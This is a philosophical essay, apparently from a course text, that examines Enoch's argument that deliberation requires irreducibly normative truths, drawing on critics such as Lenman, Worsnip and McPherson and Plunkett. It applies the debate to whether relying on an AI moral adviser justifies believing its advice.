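Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, argues that no such definition exists. In his example, it is Christmas Eve and he is planning a long drive to Scotland. He will want to eat on the way, but only a few petrol stations will be open on Christmas Day, and he dislikes their food. He has bread at home and some chicken that will go off if he leaves it, so he should make chicken sandwiches. This is deliberation, and he can do it well or badly, but it doesn't seem to require any belief in irreducibly normative truths.

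Lenman treats the choice of a career in the same way. A sensible person wants work that pays enough, that she finds interesting and worthwhile, and that challenges her without overwhelming her. If she chooses badly, she will probably end up miserable or poor. Whether the work meets these wants is a perfectly good standard of success, and it depends only on what people care about.

Enoch replies that the standard itself is arbitrary if it rests on desires we merely happen to have. Lenman answers that desires can be arbitrary in different ways. He recalls a character invented by Warren Quinn who feels an urge to turn on radios, for no reason and with no interest in hearing them. Lenman's own character, Albert, turns on the radio because he loves Bach's Mass in B minor, has a free hour, and thinks that enjoying great music is an important part of a good life. Albert has thousands of desires,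 and he can examine each in light of the others. Lenman grants that the whole collection is contingent, since Albert could have been born with different tastes, but he thinks it can still serve as a standard.

Lenman calls thinking that aims to do well by our deepest concerns, and takes no interest in robust normative truths, "schmeliberation". He says it feels exactly like deliberation and nothing like picking a packet of cereal. If he is right, Enoch cannot use how deliberation feels to show that we do more than schmeliberate. Lenman also imagines Enoch reading his critics and losing his faith in robust realism. Enoch would still care about his family, his unfinished book and justice, and would go on working out what to do about them. Lenman agrees that we could not give up deliberation as we might give up smoking, but he thinks this is true only of schmeliberation.

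The story about Enoch's loss of faith is not decisive, because the question is whether he would have less reason to deliberate, and he might continue even if he did. As Kelley remarks in defending Enoch's argument, people can do what they have little reason to do. But it is not clear that Enoch would have less reason. On Lenman's view, to call something a reason is to express desires that we have examined and still identify with, so Enoch would keep his reasons if he kept those desires. On Enoch's own view, those desires would no longer give him any reason. We therefore seem to need to know what reasons are before we can tell whether deliberation needs irreducibly normative truths, but the argument was meant to help us find out what reasons are.

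The care-home case is harder for Lenman than the sandwich case. Suppose that everything the woman wants fits with selling her father's house, and his refusal matters to her only as an obstacle. A realist will say that she cares about the wrong things, even if no amount of reflection on her own desires would ever show her this. Lenman can agree, since in saying so he would be expressing his own concern for people like her father, and he need not add that an independent truth supports his view. Many people will feel that this leaves something out. But if they are right, their conviction is evidence for realism regardless of what deliberation needs. The woman has no trouble deliberating, since she can compare estate agents and draw up a timetable.

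### Rivals who also deliberate

Lenman is an expressivist, but several other theories also seem to allow deliberation to have a point. Constructivists, for example, hold that normative truths depend on our attitudes. On one version, the woman ought to do whatever she would favour if she were well informed and had made her values consistent. Her question then has an answer that she doesn't yet know and could easily get wrong, so she has something to discover and is not just picking.

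An expressivist has to say something subtler, because on his view there may be nothing to discover. The course handout *Robust realism* (2026) points out that he can agree that deliberating feels like discovering truths but deny that the feeling reveals what exists. Lenman adds that expressivism does not turn deliberation into self-examination. If the woman's thought that she must not move her father expresses her concern for him, the thought is still about him, not about her concern.

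Enoch has a separate argument against both views, based on how we should treat disagreements. If two sisters disagree about where to have dinner, they should compromise, because only their preferences are at stake. If they disagree about whether the earth is flat, the one who thinks it is round need not compromise. Enoch thinks that moral disagreements are like the second kind. A sister who believes that it would be wrong to move their father should not agree to toss a coin over it. He argues that if moral judgements only reported or expressed preferences, she should agree. This argument works well against someone who thinks moral judgements are on a par with a preference for Italian food, but less well against more careful theories. An expressivist can say that moral attitudes differ from tastes in food because we are not prepared to compromise on them. Faraci finds that Enoch's case against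 such expressivists comes close to simply insisting that they cannot have the objectivity they claim.

Naturalists may be Enoch's most difficult opponents. As Faraci says, a naturalist can agree with Enoch that deliberation needs normative truths and add that these truths are natural facts. McPherson and Plunkett especially doubt that deliberation needs more than belief in natural moral facts. Enoch's chief reply is that normative facts are just too different from natural ones to be among them, but most naturalists do not share that intuition. He says at the end of his book that he wishes he had more to say against them. Faraci suggests that a naturalist could finish the book more confident in naturalism, because she can use Enoch's argument from deliberation to support it.

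It is also doubtful whether any truths, natural or not, could do what Enoch wants. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) argues against another realist, Timothy Williamson, that knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do if what we know is simply a fact. The woman might learn that she ought not to move her father and still have to decide whether to move him. Enoch can accept this, because something can be indispensable without being sufficient, as flour is for bread. But Clarke-Doane also suggests that normative knowledge may not be necessary for settling deliberation, and if that is right, it supports Lenman.

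The case for normative truths of some kind therefore looks much stronger than the case for irreducible ones. Deliberation is hard to make sense of if all answers are equally good, but the rival theories can all deny that they are. To establish robust realism, Enoch has to show that their accounts are inadequate, and the contrast between deliberating and picking doesn't show this.

### Some normative truths or other

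Even if Enoch is right about all of this, he has not shown what any of the normative truths are. He says that explanation needs, in the first instance, whatever our best explanations turn out to refer to, rather than electrons in particular. We believe in electrons because physicists have found that those explanations refer to them, and we would stop if better explanations did not. In the same way, deliberation needs there to be some normative truths or other. Kelley gives the example of believing that a friend's pain is a reason to help him. You could give up that belief and still have every reason to go on deliberating about what to do.

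The point applies especially to the question someone is deliberating about. While the woman is working out whether she may move her father, she has to treat the answer as open. Her deliberation may presuppose that there is an answer, but it can't presuppose that the answer is no.

The argument also does not show by itself that any of these truths are moral. The man choosing between law and philosophy needs some choices to be better than others, but they could be better only for him. Enoch devotes a separate chapter to the step from normative truths in general to moral ones.

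If we are prima facie justified in relying on our normative intuitions, as Enoch and Schechter claim, we are presumably justified in some particular beliefs that rest on them. Kelley doubts that the account applies to intuitions, because we could do without any given intuition, or any given group of them, and still have plenty of reason to deliberate. In any case, the claim concerns the woman's own intuitions, not the adviser's answers. The conclusion of Enoch's argument, that there are irreducibly normative truths, could be true even if every answer the adviser had ever given her was wrong.

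## The view that one may act on advice without believing it

Whatever deliberation presupposes, the woman deciding about her father could act on the AI's answer without believing it. People often act on claims that they doubt or have no opinion about. If reliance on an adviser works the same way, it may not need to justify believing what the adviser says.

### The lawyer's premise

L. Jonathan Cohen, a British philosopher, called this attitude acceptance. He defined accepting a claim as adopting a policy of "deeming, positing, or postulating" it as a premise in some or all contexts (quoted in Soter, *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*). Soter gives the example of a lawyer who believes, on the evidence, that her client is guilty. While trying the case, she accepts that he is innocent and plans her questions to the witnesses on that basis, but she can drop the premise at brunch with friends.

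She cannot choose to believe in his innocence, because we normally form beliefs in response to evidence, whether we want to or not. But she can choose to accept it, and her professional duty is a good reason to do so. Beliefs also don't change with the occasion. As Soter says, it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays, but not on Thursdays, that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun.

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. A juror who has read in a newspaper about the defendant's earlier convictions may not be able to help believing that he did it, but she can still limit what she accepts to what the prosecution has proved.

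Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, draws a similar distinction for advice. He imagines an app that answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. A user could believe its answers or only act on them, as Howell does when he wears the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view on whether it looks best. He sees nothing wrong with doing this about shirts but suspects that something is wrong with it in moral matters. He still allows that someone who would otherwise risk doing wrong should perhaps almost always defer, and he is inclined to think the fault lies in the person, not the act.

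### An adviser that is usually wrong

Suppose the woman has three options. She can move her father into a care home, have him live with her, or keep him where he is and pay for carers. Exactly one of these is right, she has no idea which, and the other two are equally bad. If she picks at random, she has a one in three chance of being right. Suppose she also knows that her adviser gets questions like this right 45 per cent of the time. (How she could know this is a separate problem.) Following the adviser gives her better odds than picking at random, so it would be foolish to ignore it. But when it tells her to keep her father where he is, there is a 55 per cent chance that this is wrong, so she should not believe it.

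So we can be justified in relying on an adviser without being justified in believing it. The argument from reliance depends on the assumption that an adviser can help us decide well only if its answers are mostly true, but this adviser helps even though most of its answers are false.

The example depends on how the adviser's mistakes are distributed. If the care home were the right choice every time the adviser wrongly recommended staying put, it would have a 55 per cent chance of being right, and she should choose it instead. If the mistakes are evenly divided, each of the other options has a 27.5 per cent chance, and the adviser's recommendation is the most likely to be right.

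For the same reason, the example needs at least three options. The woman's original question, whether she may move her father, has only two answers. If an adviser were right about such questions 45 per cent of the time, she would do better to do the opposite of what it said. On a yes-or-no question, any adviser worth following gives answers that are more likely true than false. Even so, if the adviser were right 55 per cent of the time, she would have some reason to follow it, but few people would say that she was justified in believing it.

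She may not need to accept the adviser's answer either. She believes that keeping her father at home is more likely to be right than either alternative, and this belief and her wish to do right by him are enough to explain what she does. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, argues that two well-known notions of acceptance, Bas van Fraassen's and Michael Bratman's, reduce to combinations of simpler elements and are useful only as shorthand, which seems right in this example.

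Thinking in terms of chances is also safer. On Cohen's account, someone who accepts several claims also accepts whatever she can see follows from them. If the woman accepts five of the adviser's answers, she therefore accepts that all five are right. If its mistakes are unrelated, the chance of that is less than 2 per cent. Each answer might be the best available bet, but a plan that needs all five to be right would be a bad one. Acceptance is still convenient once she has decided, since it would be hard to keep track of probabilities while ringing care agencies.

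### Taking advice without moral facts

The 45 per cent case assumes that one of the options really is right. Michał Klincewicz and Lily Frank made a proposal that seems to avoid this assumption. Lu reports it as an account of the least demanding stance from which a person could accept an AI's moral advice. The stance combines three views:

- cognitivism, on which moral judgements are beliefs and moral claims can be true or false;
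- antirealism, on which there are no moral facts, or at least none independent of our minds;
- externalism, on which someone can make a moral judgement without being at all motivated to act on it.

Frank and Klincewicz (2016) wrote the original paper, *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, for a different purpose. They wanted to find the least demanding assumptions for an engineer building an AI that makes moral judgements. They prefer cognitivism because existing programming techniques mostly process symbols and sentences, and it is hard to say how one would program an emotion. They prefer externalism because it is a mystery what motivation would be in a machine. They think a machine that detects moral facts, which they call a moral microscope, is far beyond what engineers can build. They describe this as speculation and concede that being easy to implement does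 not make up for a view being wrong about morality.

A machine that is easy to build may still be hard to take advice from. Externalism causes the woman no difficulty, since she could take good advice from a doctor who did not care whether she followed it. Antirealism is more of a problem. The engineer only has to build a machine that does not need to detect moral facts, and can do so without denying that they exist. Frank and Klincewicz themselves say that simulating human moral judgement is compatible with every metaethical position.

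A user who does deny that there are moral facts needs a different reason to follow the adviser. Frank and Klincewicz think that the closest existing view to their combination is fictionalism, on which our moral judgements are systematically mistaken but we should go on making them for practical reasons. If the woman were a fictionalist, she would believe that the adviser's answer was false and accept it anyway, much as the lawyer accepts her client's innocence. She might do this because families who talk about right and wrong treat each other better. Her reason could no longer be that the adviser is right more often than she would be by picking, since she would think that no answer to her question is right.

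Klincewicz and Frank later raised a similar problem themselves in *Making Metaethics Work for AI* (2018), which compares an antirealist moral adviser to an automated food critic. They think such an adviser carries fewer risks than a realist one, because it does not claim to have discovered moral facts and so cannot mislead anyone about them. But they conclude that its users would have no reason to prefer its advice to their own intuitions, except where it supplied factual information, such as the likely consequences of an action.

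This conclusion is a little too strong. Howell describes someone who asks his priest whether to lie to his parents about how well they brought him up. He values both honesty and honouring his parents, and the priest, who shares these values, is better at working out what they imply. An AI adviser could likewise work out what the woman's values imply, even if there were no moral facts beyond what she cares about, and she could have evidence that it was usually right. But that would be evidence for a belief about her own values, and a fictionalist would still think it false that she ought not to move her father.

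### The risk to her father

In *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, David Enoch (2014) argues that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes morally required. He assumes that people really can wrong each other. As he summarises the argument in *Moral Deference*, we are obliged, all else being equal, to minimise the risk that we do wrong. If someone else is a better judge than we are, refusing to follow them makes us more likely to wrong other people.

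Suppose the woman answers yes-or-no questions like hers correctly 70 per cent of the time and the adviser does so 90 per cent of the time. The risk that she wrongs her father is then 30 per cent if she goes by her own judgement and 10 per cent if she follows the adviser. She may value making up her own mind, but it is hard to see why her father should bear the additional risk.

The condition that all else is equal matters. If the adviser made 10 mistakes for every 30 of hers, but each was four times as serious, the expected harm from following it would be greater (40 against 30). She therefore needs to know what kinds of mistakes it makes as well as how many.

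The argument applies directly to her actions, because moving her father might wrong him. It is much less clear that a belief alone could wrong him. Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, deny that beliefs wrong people and observe that someone who commits a fallacy typically owes nobody an apology. If they are right, her father has no complaint about what she privately thinks, as long as she treats him properly. The duty to minimise risk then gives her a reason to follow the adviser but no reason to believe it.

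She has a reason to be confident in the adviser's answer, but that reason is its 90 per cent reliability, not her duty. If that figure is all she knows, her credence in the answer (her degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) should be 0.9. It should also be 0.9 if the question is about a character in a novel, whom nobody can wrong. If she had no idea how reliable the adviser was, she would still have a duty not to expose her father to needless risk, but she could not infer from that duty how likely the answer was to be true.

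Usually she knows something else as well, namely what she thinks herself. Suppose her mistakes and the adviser's are unrelated. In 100 cases, they can then expect the following:

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Woman right | 63 | 7 |
| Woman wrong | 27 | 3 |

They disagree in 34 cases, and the adviser is right in 27 of these. So her credence in its answer should be about 0.79 if she learns that they disagree, and about 0.95 if she learns that they agree. The figure of 0.9 is the average over all cases. Following the adviser changes what she does only when they disagree, so 0.79 matters more for Enoch's argument. It is still high enough to make following the adviser the safer choice. If they tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they have absorbed the same assumptions, their agreement should reassure her less.

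Philosophers disagree about whether a high credence is enough for justified belief. Many think you should not simply believe that your lottery ticket will lose, even if you are 99.9 per cent sure that it will. The moral stakes can also affect how much evidence a belief needs, according to a view called moral encroachment, which Enoch and Spectre distinguish from the claim that beliefs can wrong people. On this view, a credence of 0.79 might be enough for a belief about which shirt to wear but not for one about whether to move her father. She should follow the adviser either way, so Enoch's argument does not require her to resolve this dispute.

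### Deliberating on premises one does not believe

One can deliberate sincerely with premises one does not believe. A lawyer who does not believe her client is innocent can still sincerely accept that he is when deciding which witness to call. But she could not sincerely use the same premise to decide whether to hire him as a babysitter, because then it would matter whether he really was innocent.

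If the woman accepts that she ought not to move her father, she can go on to deliberate sincerely about carers, a gas alarm and what to tell the relatives. But accepting the answer only lets her stop asking her original question, whether to move him, and does not help her work it out.

She can, however, deliberate sincerely about what to do when she cannot tell what is right. She believes that the adviser is a better judge than she is, and that she ought to follow the better judge when someone else will suffer for her mistakes. She can therefore sincerely conclude that she should follow the adviser, even if she has no firm belief that its answer is correct.

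Someone who acts on an AI adviser's judgement without believing it may still believe that she ought to follow the better judge, which is itself a normative belief. She could try to accept that premise without believing it too, but then we could ask why she accepts it rather than a rule of tossing a coin. Any reason she gave would be another normative claim. If she never believes that anything counts in favour of what she is doing, it is hard to see how her choice differs from an arbitrary one. So it seems possible to deliberate from some premises one does not believe, but probably not without any normative beliefs at all.

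Enoch admits that there is something fishy about even fully justified moral deference. In *Moral Deference*, he explains this by the emotions connected with moral judgement, which respond to particular good or bad things rather than to goodness or badness in the abstract. If the woman keeps her father at home because the adviser is usually right, she cares about doing the right thing, whatever it is, but she isn't responding to her father, because his dread of leaving plays no part in her thinking. This may be a loss, though her father would presumably prefer it to being wrongly moved out.

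She may also find it hard to accept advice without believing it. Soter describes beliefs as guiding our reasoning by default, without conscious supervision, and acceptance as a conscious act. Soter thinks that when we accept what we do not believe, we block the usual effects of our beliefs by the same mechanisms we use to regulate our emotional responses. The lawyer has to do this for the length of a trial. The woman has no contrary belief to block if she has no view of her own, but she would have to rely on her adviser's judgements for years without coming to believe them. The experiment with moral dilemmas suggested that people may start to find advice plausible after following it, so she could easily come to believe it without any new evidence.

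What she says to others matters too. Howell thinks it would be strange for him to assert that plaid looks great on plaid if he could not see that for himself. If the woman tells her relatives that it would be wrong to move her father, they will probably think she believes it. It would be more honest to say that she has decided not to move him because the adviser is a better judge of such things than she is.

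### Accepting that there is a right answer

Enoch's argument for robust realism may also face a problem, because the commitment to normative reasons that he finds in anyone who deliberates might only be a form of acceptance.

Imagine a man has lost his keys. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance they are in the house, and it is too late at night to look anywhere else. It makes sense for him to search the house, and while he searches he reasons as if the keys were there, though he does not believe they are. If he were certain he had left them at the office, the search would be pointless.

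The woman may be in a similar position. If she thinks there might be a right answer about her father, she has a reason to look for it even without believing that there is one, especially as so much depends on it. But if she were certain that there was none, she could hardly keep looking, and this is the fictionalist's difficulty. The lawyer's example does not help the fictionalist. The lawyer accepts something she believes to be false, but her work is worth doing even if her client is guilty, whereas looking for a right answer is worth doing only if there may be one.

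None of this refutes Enoch's premise that deliberation needs irreducibly normative truths, because that premise is about the truths, not our attitudes to them. The man will find his keys in the house only if they are there, whatever he accepts. Similarly, if Enoch is right about what deliberation is, it can succeed only if there are normative truths. The problem is with the step from this need to justified belief, since the man's need for the keys to be in the house does not make it any more likely that they are.

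## Whether being needed in deliberation is a reason to think something true

Enoch's first premise is that we are epistemically justified in believing in anything needed for a project that is rationally non-optional. He thinks deliberation is such a project for all of us, unlike looking for lost keys. Most people who believe in electrons accept something like this premise when the project is explanation. Someone could agree with everything else Enoch says about deliberation and still deny that being needed for deliberation justifies belief in the way that being needed for explanation does.

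### What explanation needs

Enoch supports the premise with the general claim that he and Schechter defend about basic methods. Worsnip accepts that claim for the sake of argument but points out that it is about methods, whereas the premise is about things, such as electrons or normative truths. Enoch does not explain how to get from one to the other. Worsnip therefore works out the most charitable route for the case of explanation, which runs roughly:

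1. We are prima facie justified in using a basic method if a project we may not abandon has no chance of success without it.
2. We may not abandon the project of explaining the world.
3. That project has no chance of success without inference to the best explanation.
4. So we are prima facie justified in using inference to the best explanation.
5. When we conclude that something exists because our explanations need it, we are using inference to the best explanation.
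6. So we are justified in believing in the things that our explanations need.

The argument looks sound if we add Worsnip's small correction that we must be justified in thinking our explanations need the thing. Someone who guesses correctly that physics needs electrons is not yet justified in believing in them.

Explanation needs both a method, inference to the best explanation, and the things our best explanations refer to, such as electrons. The argument depends on both needs. If we could explain the world perfectly well without ever inferring that something exists from how much it explains, the claim about methods would give us no reason to trust that inference, even if our explanations still referred to electrons.

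Suppose Enoch is right that deliberation needs irreducibly normative truths. For the parallel to hold, deliberation must also need the method of inferring that something exists from the fact that deliberation needs it. Worsnip calls this method "inference to a presupposition of deliberation" and argues that it is not part of deliberating. When the woman thinks about her father, she considers his wishes, the gas and her own exhaustion. She does not reason that her deliberation would be pointless without a right answer and that there must therefore be one. Someone might reason that way when doing metaethics, but rationality does not require anyone to do metaethics.

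This shows that the claim about methods supports Enoch's premise for explanation but not for deliberation. That is the principled difference he challenged his opponents to find, though it does not show that the premise is false. The argument from reliance on an AI adviser has the same gap. Consulting the adviser is part of how the woman deliberates, but inferring that its answers are true because she depends on them is not, since she could consult it every day for years without making that inference.

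### Normative reasoning as the method

A defender of Enoch might say that Worsnip has picked the wrong method, and that the method deliberation needs is normative reasoning. For example, the woman may start from the principle that families should respect a competent adult's refusal. Then she notices that she would not respect her father's refusal to stop driving if his eyesight failed, so she revises the principle. Philosophers call this adjustment of principles and particular judgements to each other the method of reflective equilibrium, and it is hard to imagine deliberating for long without something like it. Enoch suggested a similar idea in correspondence with Worsnip, but acknowledged that it would be a major change to his book's argument.

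Worsnip answers that normative reasoning takes us from considerations, such as the father's refusal, to conclusions about what to do, whereas the argument requires a method for inferring that something exists from the fact that deliberation needs it. If we grant the claim about methods, it follows at most that the conclusions of our normative reasoning are generally justified. That would be a significant result, but many of Enoch's opponents already accept it. A constructivist, for example, agrees that the woman can be justified in believing that she ought to respect her father's wishes.

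The result may still be worth more than this suggests. If she is justified in believing that she ought to respect his wishes, she is also justified in believing that there is something she ought to do. That is enough for the existence claim, so an error theorist has to resist the result. It would give Enoch an argument for normative truths of some kind, but he would still need a separate argument that they are irreducible, as robust realism holds.

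This reply is little help to someone who relies on an AI adviser, because it covers only conclusions that people reach by their own normative reasoning. If the woman asks the adviser whether she may move her father and acts on the answer, the answer has replaced that reasoning.

### Hallie and the demon

McPherson and Plunkett reject the claim about methods itself. They begin with Hallie, who believes she sounds exactly like Steve Perry, the singer of Journey, when she sings "Don't Stop Believin'" in the shower. Her friends have told her that she doesn't, and she could hear this for herself if she listened. Then a demon tells her that he will torture every creature that can feel if she ever gives up the belief. Hallie now has an overwhelming moral reason to keep her belief, but still has no epistemic justification for it. The obvious explanation is that the threat has no connection with how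 she sounds.

McPherson and Plunkett conclude from this that any explanation of why a basic method justifies belief must appeal to some positive connection between the method and the truth of the beliefs it governs. They deliberately leave open what the connection is. It might be that the method is reliable, that a responsible seeker of truth would use it, or that nobody could seek the truth without it. Most epistemologists accept some requirement of this sort. Many of the philosopher Stephen Stich's colleagues assumed he was joking when he argued that truth should not be the aim of inquiry.

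The connection must not only exist but also explain why the method justifies belief. On one possible theory, a method justifies belief because God has commanded us to trust it. Even if God made sure that all the methods he commands are reliable, the theory would still give the wrong reason for trusting them. Similarly, tea leaves have nothing to do with the future, and no project we are rationally required to pursue depends on reading them. Only the first of these facts seems to explain why reading tea leaves does not justify beliefs about the future.

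According to McPherson and Plunkett, Enoch's account of why we may trust our senses is like the bad explanation of the tea leaves, since it appeals to the needs of a project and not to truth. This seems a little harsh for perception, where the project is largely one of finding things out, so need and truth go together. But the claim about methods covers every project that we cannot rationally abandon, whatever its aim, and its explanation of why a method justifies belief does not appeal to truth.

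Testimony shows why this matters. Philosophers have long disputed whether we may believe what other people tell us without first having evidence that they are reliable. Living well with others is plausibly a project we must not abandon, and we could not do it without trusting most of what they tell us. So Enoch's account seems to settle the dispute in favour of trust. McPherson and Plunkett think this is the wrong kind of consideration to settle it. Someone who trusted nobody would have a wretched life, but that has no bearing on how often other people are right.

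If a person cannot manage without an AI adviser, her dependence might be a reason to keep asking for advice, but it is not evidence about the adviser's accuracy.

### Sally, Declan and Marjorie

On Enoch's account, which methods are basic depends on what a thinker can do. A godlike being who knew everything directly would not need senses, so perception would not give it basic justification. McPherson and Plunkett think Enoch is right to make his account relative in this way, since the needs of a very different creature are irrelevant to what we should believe. But they argue that it leads to unacceptable results.

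Their main example compares an ordinary woman called Sally with Sparky, an artificial intelligence that has genuine beliefs. The two have always received exactly the same sensory evidence, and they have the same powers of memory and reasoning. Sparky trusts the same testimony about right and wrong as Sally and is convinced by the same thought experiments. The only difference is that Sparky cannot deliberate about what to do, so its conclusions about ethics are purely theoretical, whereas Sally often acts on hers.

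Enoch's account seems to give Sally a justification that Sparky lacks for believing in ethical facts, because she has to deliberate and Sparky does not. But it is very hard to see what Sparky is missing. Sally remembers deliberating, so she is justified in some beliefs about her own past that Sparky is not justified in holding. That should make no difference to how justified each of them is in believing that cruelty, or anything else, is wrong.

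In a case involving only one person, Declan has never thought about whether there are ethical facts. One day a demon switches off his ability to deliberate, without his noticing, and changes nothing else. On a straightforward reading of Enoch, Declan now has less justification for believing in ethical facts than he did before. If the demon had instead erased his memory of breakfast, we would readily agree that he had lost some justification for his beliefs about what he ate. But losing the ability to deliberate does not seem to deprive him of any evidence about ethics.

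Marjorie's case is different because it concerns an ordinary fact about the world. She has strong evidence that whenever she decides to do something, scientists prevent her decision from having any effect. The evidence is misleading. The scientists have tampered with her perception and memory, but her decisions work normally. Marjorie would have little reason to deliberate if her decisions never affected what she did, so deliberation requires that they sometimes do. It follows from Enoch's premise that, before looking at any of her evidence, she has some justification for believing this, which she can set against all of that evidence.

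Enoch can say that Marjorie's justification is only prima facie and that her evidence outweighs it. But she should not have even a prima facie justification, because only evidence can settle whether her decisions cause her actions, and wanting her deliberation to have a point is not evidence. This seems the most damaging of the three cases, because Enoch cannot explain it away by saying that ethical truths are special. McPherson and Plunkett add that more examples are easy to construct, and they refer to one by Terence Cuneo in which we need a positive image of ourselves.

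Someone might defend Enoch by pointing out that deliberation aims at truth, since we are trying to find out what we ought to do, and that evolution may have made us fairly good at finding it out. McPherson and Plunkett reply that this would make Enoch's account like the theory about God's commands. Even if the methods that deliberation needs happen to be reliable, his explanation of why they justify belief doesn't depend on their reliability.

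The case of Sally and Sparky has a close parallel among users of an AI adviser. Suppose the woman's sister has read the same conversations and knows as much about how the system works, but makes decisions well and does not need advice. If dependence justified belief, the woman would have more reason than her sister to think the adviser's answer was correct. That is hard to accept, because they have the same evidence.

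### Other routes from deliberation to truth

These cases count against Enoch's own account, but on some other account we might be justified in believing what we need to believe in order to deliberate. McPherson and Plunkett doubt this, arguing that no account can both tie justification to truth and support an argument from the needs of deliberation. On one well-known account, perception justifies belief because it is reliable. But our needing to believe something in order to deliberate is not a reliable sign that it is true. On another account, beliefs are justified if we form them responsibly, but then we have to ask what responsibility requires. It would be morally responsible for Hallie to keep her belief about her singing, but irresponsible as a way of finding out how she sounds.

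In an earlier version of the paper, McPherson and Plunkett also consider a view on which good thinking is whatever contributes to a flourishing life. Since deliberation is part of such a life, this view might support Enoch. However, they observe that a callous torturer may acquire many justified beliefs through torture, so good thinking in the relevant sense seems compatible with living very badly.

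McPherson and Plunkett also consider three ways to keep part of Enoch's idea. The least ambitious is to say that deliberation gives us only a practical reason to believe in ethical facts. But then we might have to believe, for practical purposes, something we had no evidence for, and they find that conflict unattractive.

One could also argue from our need to work out what to believe, which clearly has to do with truth. If that project commits us to irreducible truths about reasons for belief, accepting irreducible truths about reasons for action might seem a small further step. But Enoch's argument relies heavily on what it feels like to deliberate about what to do, and working out what to believe does not feel the same. Someone who wonders whether it is raining normally thinks about the weather, not about whether she ought to believe that it is raining. And even a good account of how we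 could know about reasons for belief would not explain how we could know about reasons for action.

The remaining option is constructivism, the view that deliberating in the right way is what makes ethical claims true. If that is right, deliberation is obviously connected to ethical truth. This option seems the most promising of the three, but it abandons robust realism. It also works only for facts that deliberation could plausibly create, and Marjorie cannot make her decisions effective by deliberating about them.

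A person who relies on an AI adviser could use the constructivist route only if the adviser's answers helped make it true that she ought to do one thing or another. Constructivists usually give that role to the person's own values or reasoning. If they gave it to the adviser, its answers could not be mistaken, and nobody thinks that about current advisers.

### Free will

Marjorie's evidence is far-fetched, but ordinary people may lack something they need for deliberation, such as libertarian free will, which we have only if nothing that happens before a choice determines what we choose. Many people feel that deliberation depends on it. While the woman deliberates, both courses seem open to her, and deliberating would seem pointless if the state of her brain last week had already determined what she would do.

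Even if deliberation needs this kind of freedom, which many philosophers deny, we might not have it. Whether we do depends on how human choices come about, and our need for them to come about in a certain way is no evidence that they do. We would have to investigate what explains our choices. If so, deliberation is not an independent guide to what exists, because once we know what it needs, we still have to rely on explanation to find out whether that thing exists.

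Explanation, unlike deliberation, does not seem to leave open whether the things it relies on exist. If a proton is part of the actual explanation of a vapour trail, then the proton exists.

This contrast is slightly unfair to Enoch, because an actual explanation is by definition a correct one. Physicists once explained the behaviour of light by supposing that an ether filled all of space, but there is no ether. The fair comparison is between our best explanations so far and deliberation as we practise it, and either could depend on something that does not exist. If a person's deliberation really did discover an irreducibly normative reason, such reasons would exist, just as the things a correct explanation depends on exist.

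Even so, the search for explanations can correct mistaken beliefs about what exists in a way that deliberation cannot. Physicists discovered that there was no ether by testing the theories that relied on it and looking for better ones. But if we lack free will, the woman will not discover this by deliberating more carefully about care homes.

Enoch could also reply that he claims only prima facie justification, which a false belief can have. But he would then have to say that, before we know anything about the brain, our need to deliberate gives us some reason to believe that nothing determines our choices. That is no easier to believe than the corresponding claim about Marjorie.

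An AI adviser raises the same problem in a more familiar form. The woman may well need an adviser that gets such questions right, just as a walker lost in fog needs an accurate map. But neither can conclude from her need that the adviser or map she has is accurate.

### A normative premise

In *Should the Mathematical Fictionalist be a Moral Fictionalist too*, Mary Leng says she takes an "easy road" in the philosophy of mathematics. On this view, scientists can use mathematics without its being true, and nobody first has to restate science without numbers, as Field tried to do. So she does not think that even the needs of science justify belief in mathematical objects. Her separate objection to Enoch, according to Faraci's (2018) review of the book *Explanation in Ethics and Mathematics*, is that his argument may be objectionable because it uses normative premises, which cause no concern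 in the arguments about mathematics.

Someone who doubts that numbers exist can still agree that we ought to believe in what science needs, because that claim is not about numbers. But Enoch's argument relies on the claim that giving up deliberation is rationally unacceptable. That claim is itself normative, so someone who doubts that there are any normative truths cannot accept it without changing her mind.

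Enoch (2016) replies to her in *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics*, and Faraci thinks the reply succeeds. Her objection, like the earlier worry about circularity, matters only if Enoch is arguing with a thorough error theorist.

Enoch's argument may have an advantage over the Quine–Putnam argument about numbers, which traditionally relied on confirmational holism, a view many philosophers now reject. Without holism, we have to ask whether the particular projects in which scientists need mathematics are optional. Explaining the life cycles of cicadas may require number theory, but nobody is irrational for taking no interest in cicadas. Baker (2016), in *Non-Optional Projects*, argues that it is more plausible that all deliberation needs normative truths than that all science needs mathematical objects. This advantage does not answer the objection that being needed is not evidence of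 truth.

By Baker's standard, an AI adviser resembles number theory more than it resembles normative truths, since we need it for at most some of our deliberation. An objection like Leng's is also a bigger problem for the argument from reliance than for Enoch's. The premise of the argument from reliance is that we cannot deliberate well without the adviser. If deliberating well means reaching the right answers, the woman must have some idea which answers are right before she can accept that premise. If she gets that idea from the adviser, she has assumed that the adviser is right in order to show that it is.

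### What successful inquiry needs

Kelley takes McPherson and Plunkett's objection seriously and tries to save Enoch's argument by building a connection with truth into it. Enoch and Schechter had briefly considered a similar change, limiting their account to epistemic projects, which would have made it easier to deny that they were confusing epistemic with practical justification. They decided against it partly because it seemed to leave out our reliance on normative intuitions, which serves deliberation about what to do. Kelley replies that deliberation is an epistemic project too, since creatures like us cannot be successful inquirers without it.

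The resulting argument runs roughly:

1. A basic method is a source of epistemic justification if it is indispensable to a project that is part of being a successful inquirer.
2. Deliberating about what to do in the course of an inquiry is such a project.
3. The method of relying on what we are committed to in that kind of deliberation is indispensable to it.
4. We are committed there to irreducibly normative truths.
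5. So we are prima facie justified in believing that there are such truths.

A successful inquirer reaches the truth often enough. Kelley rules out defining success as reaching justified beliefs, because the account would then use justification to explain justification.

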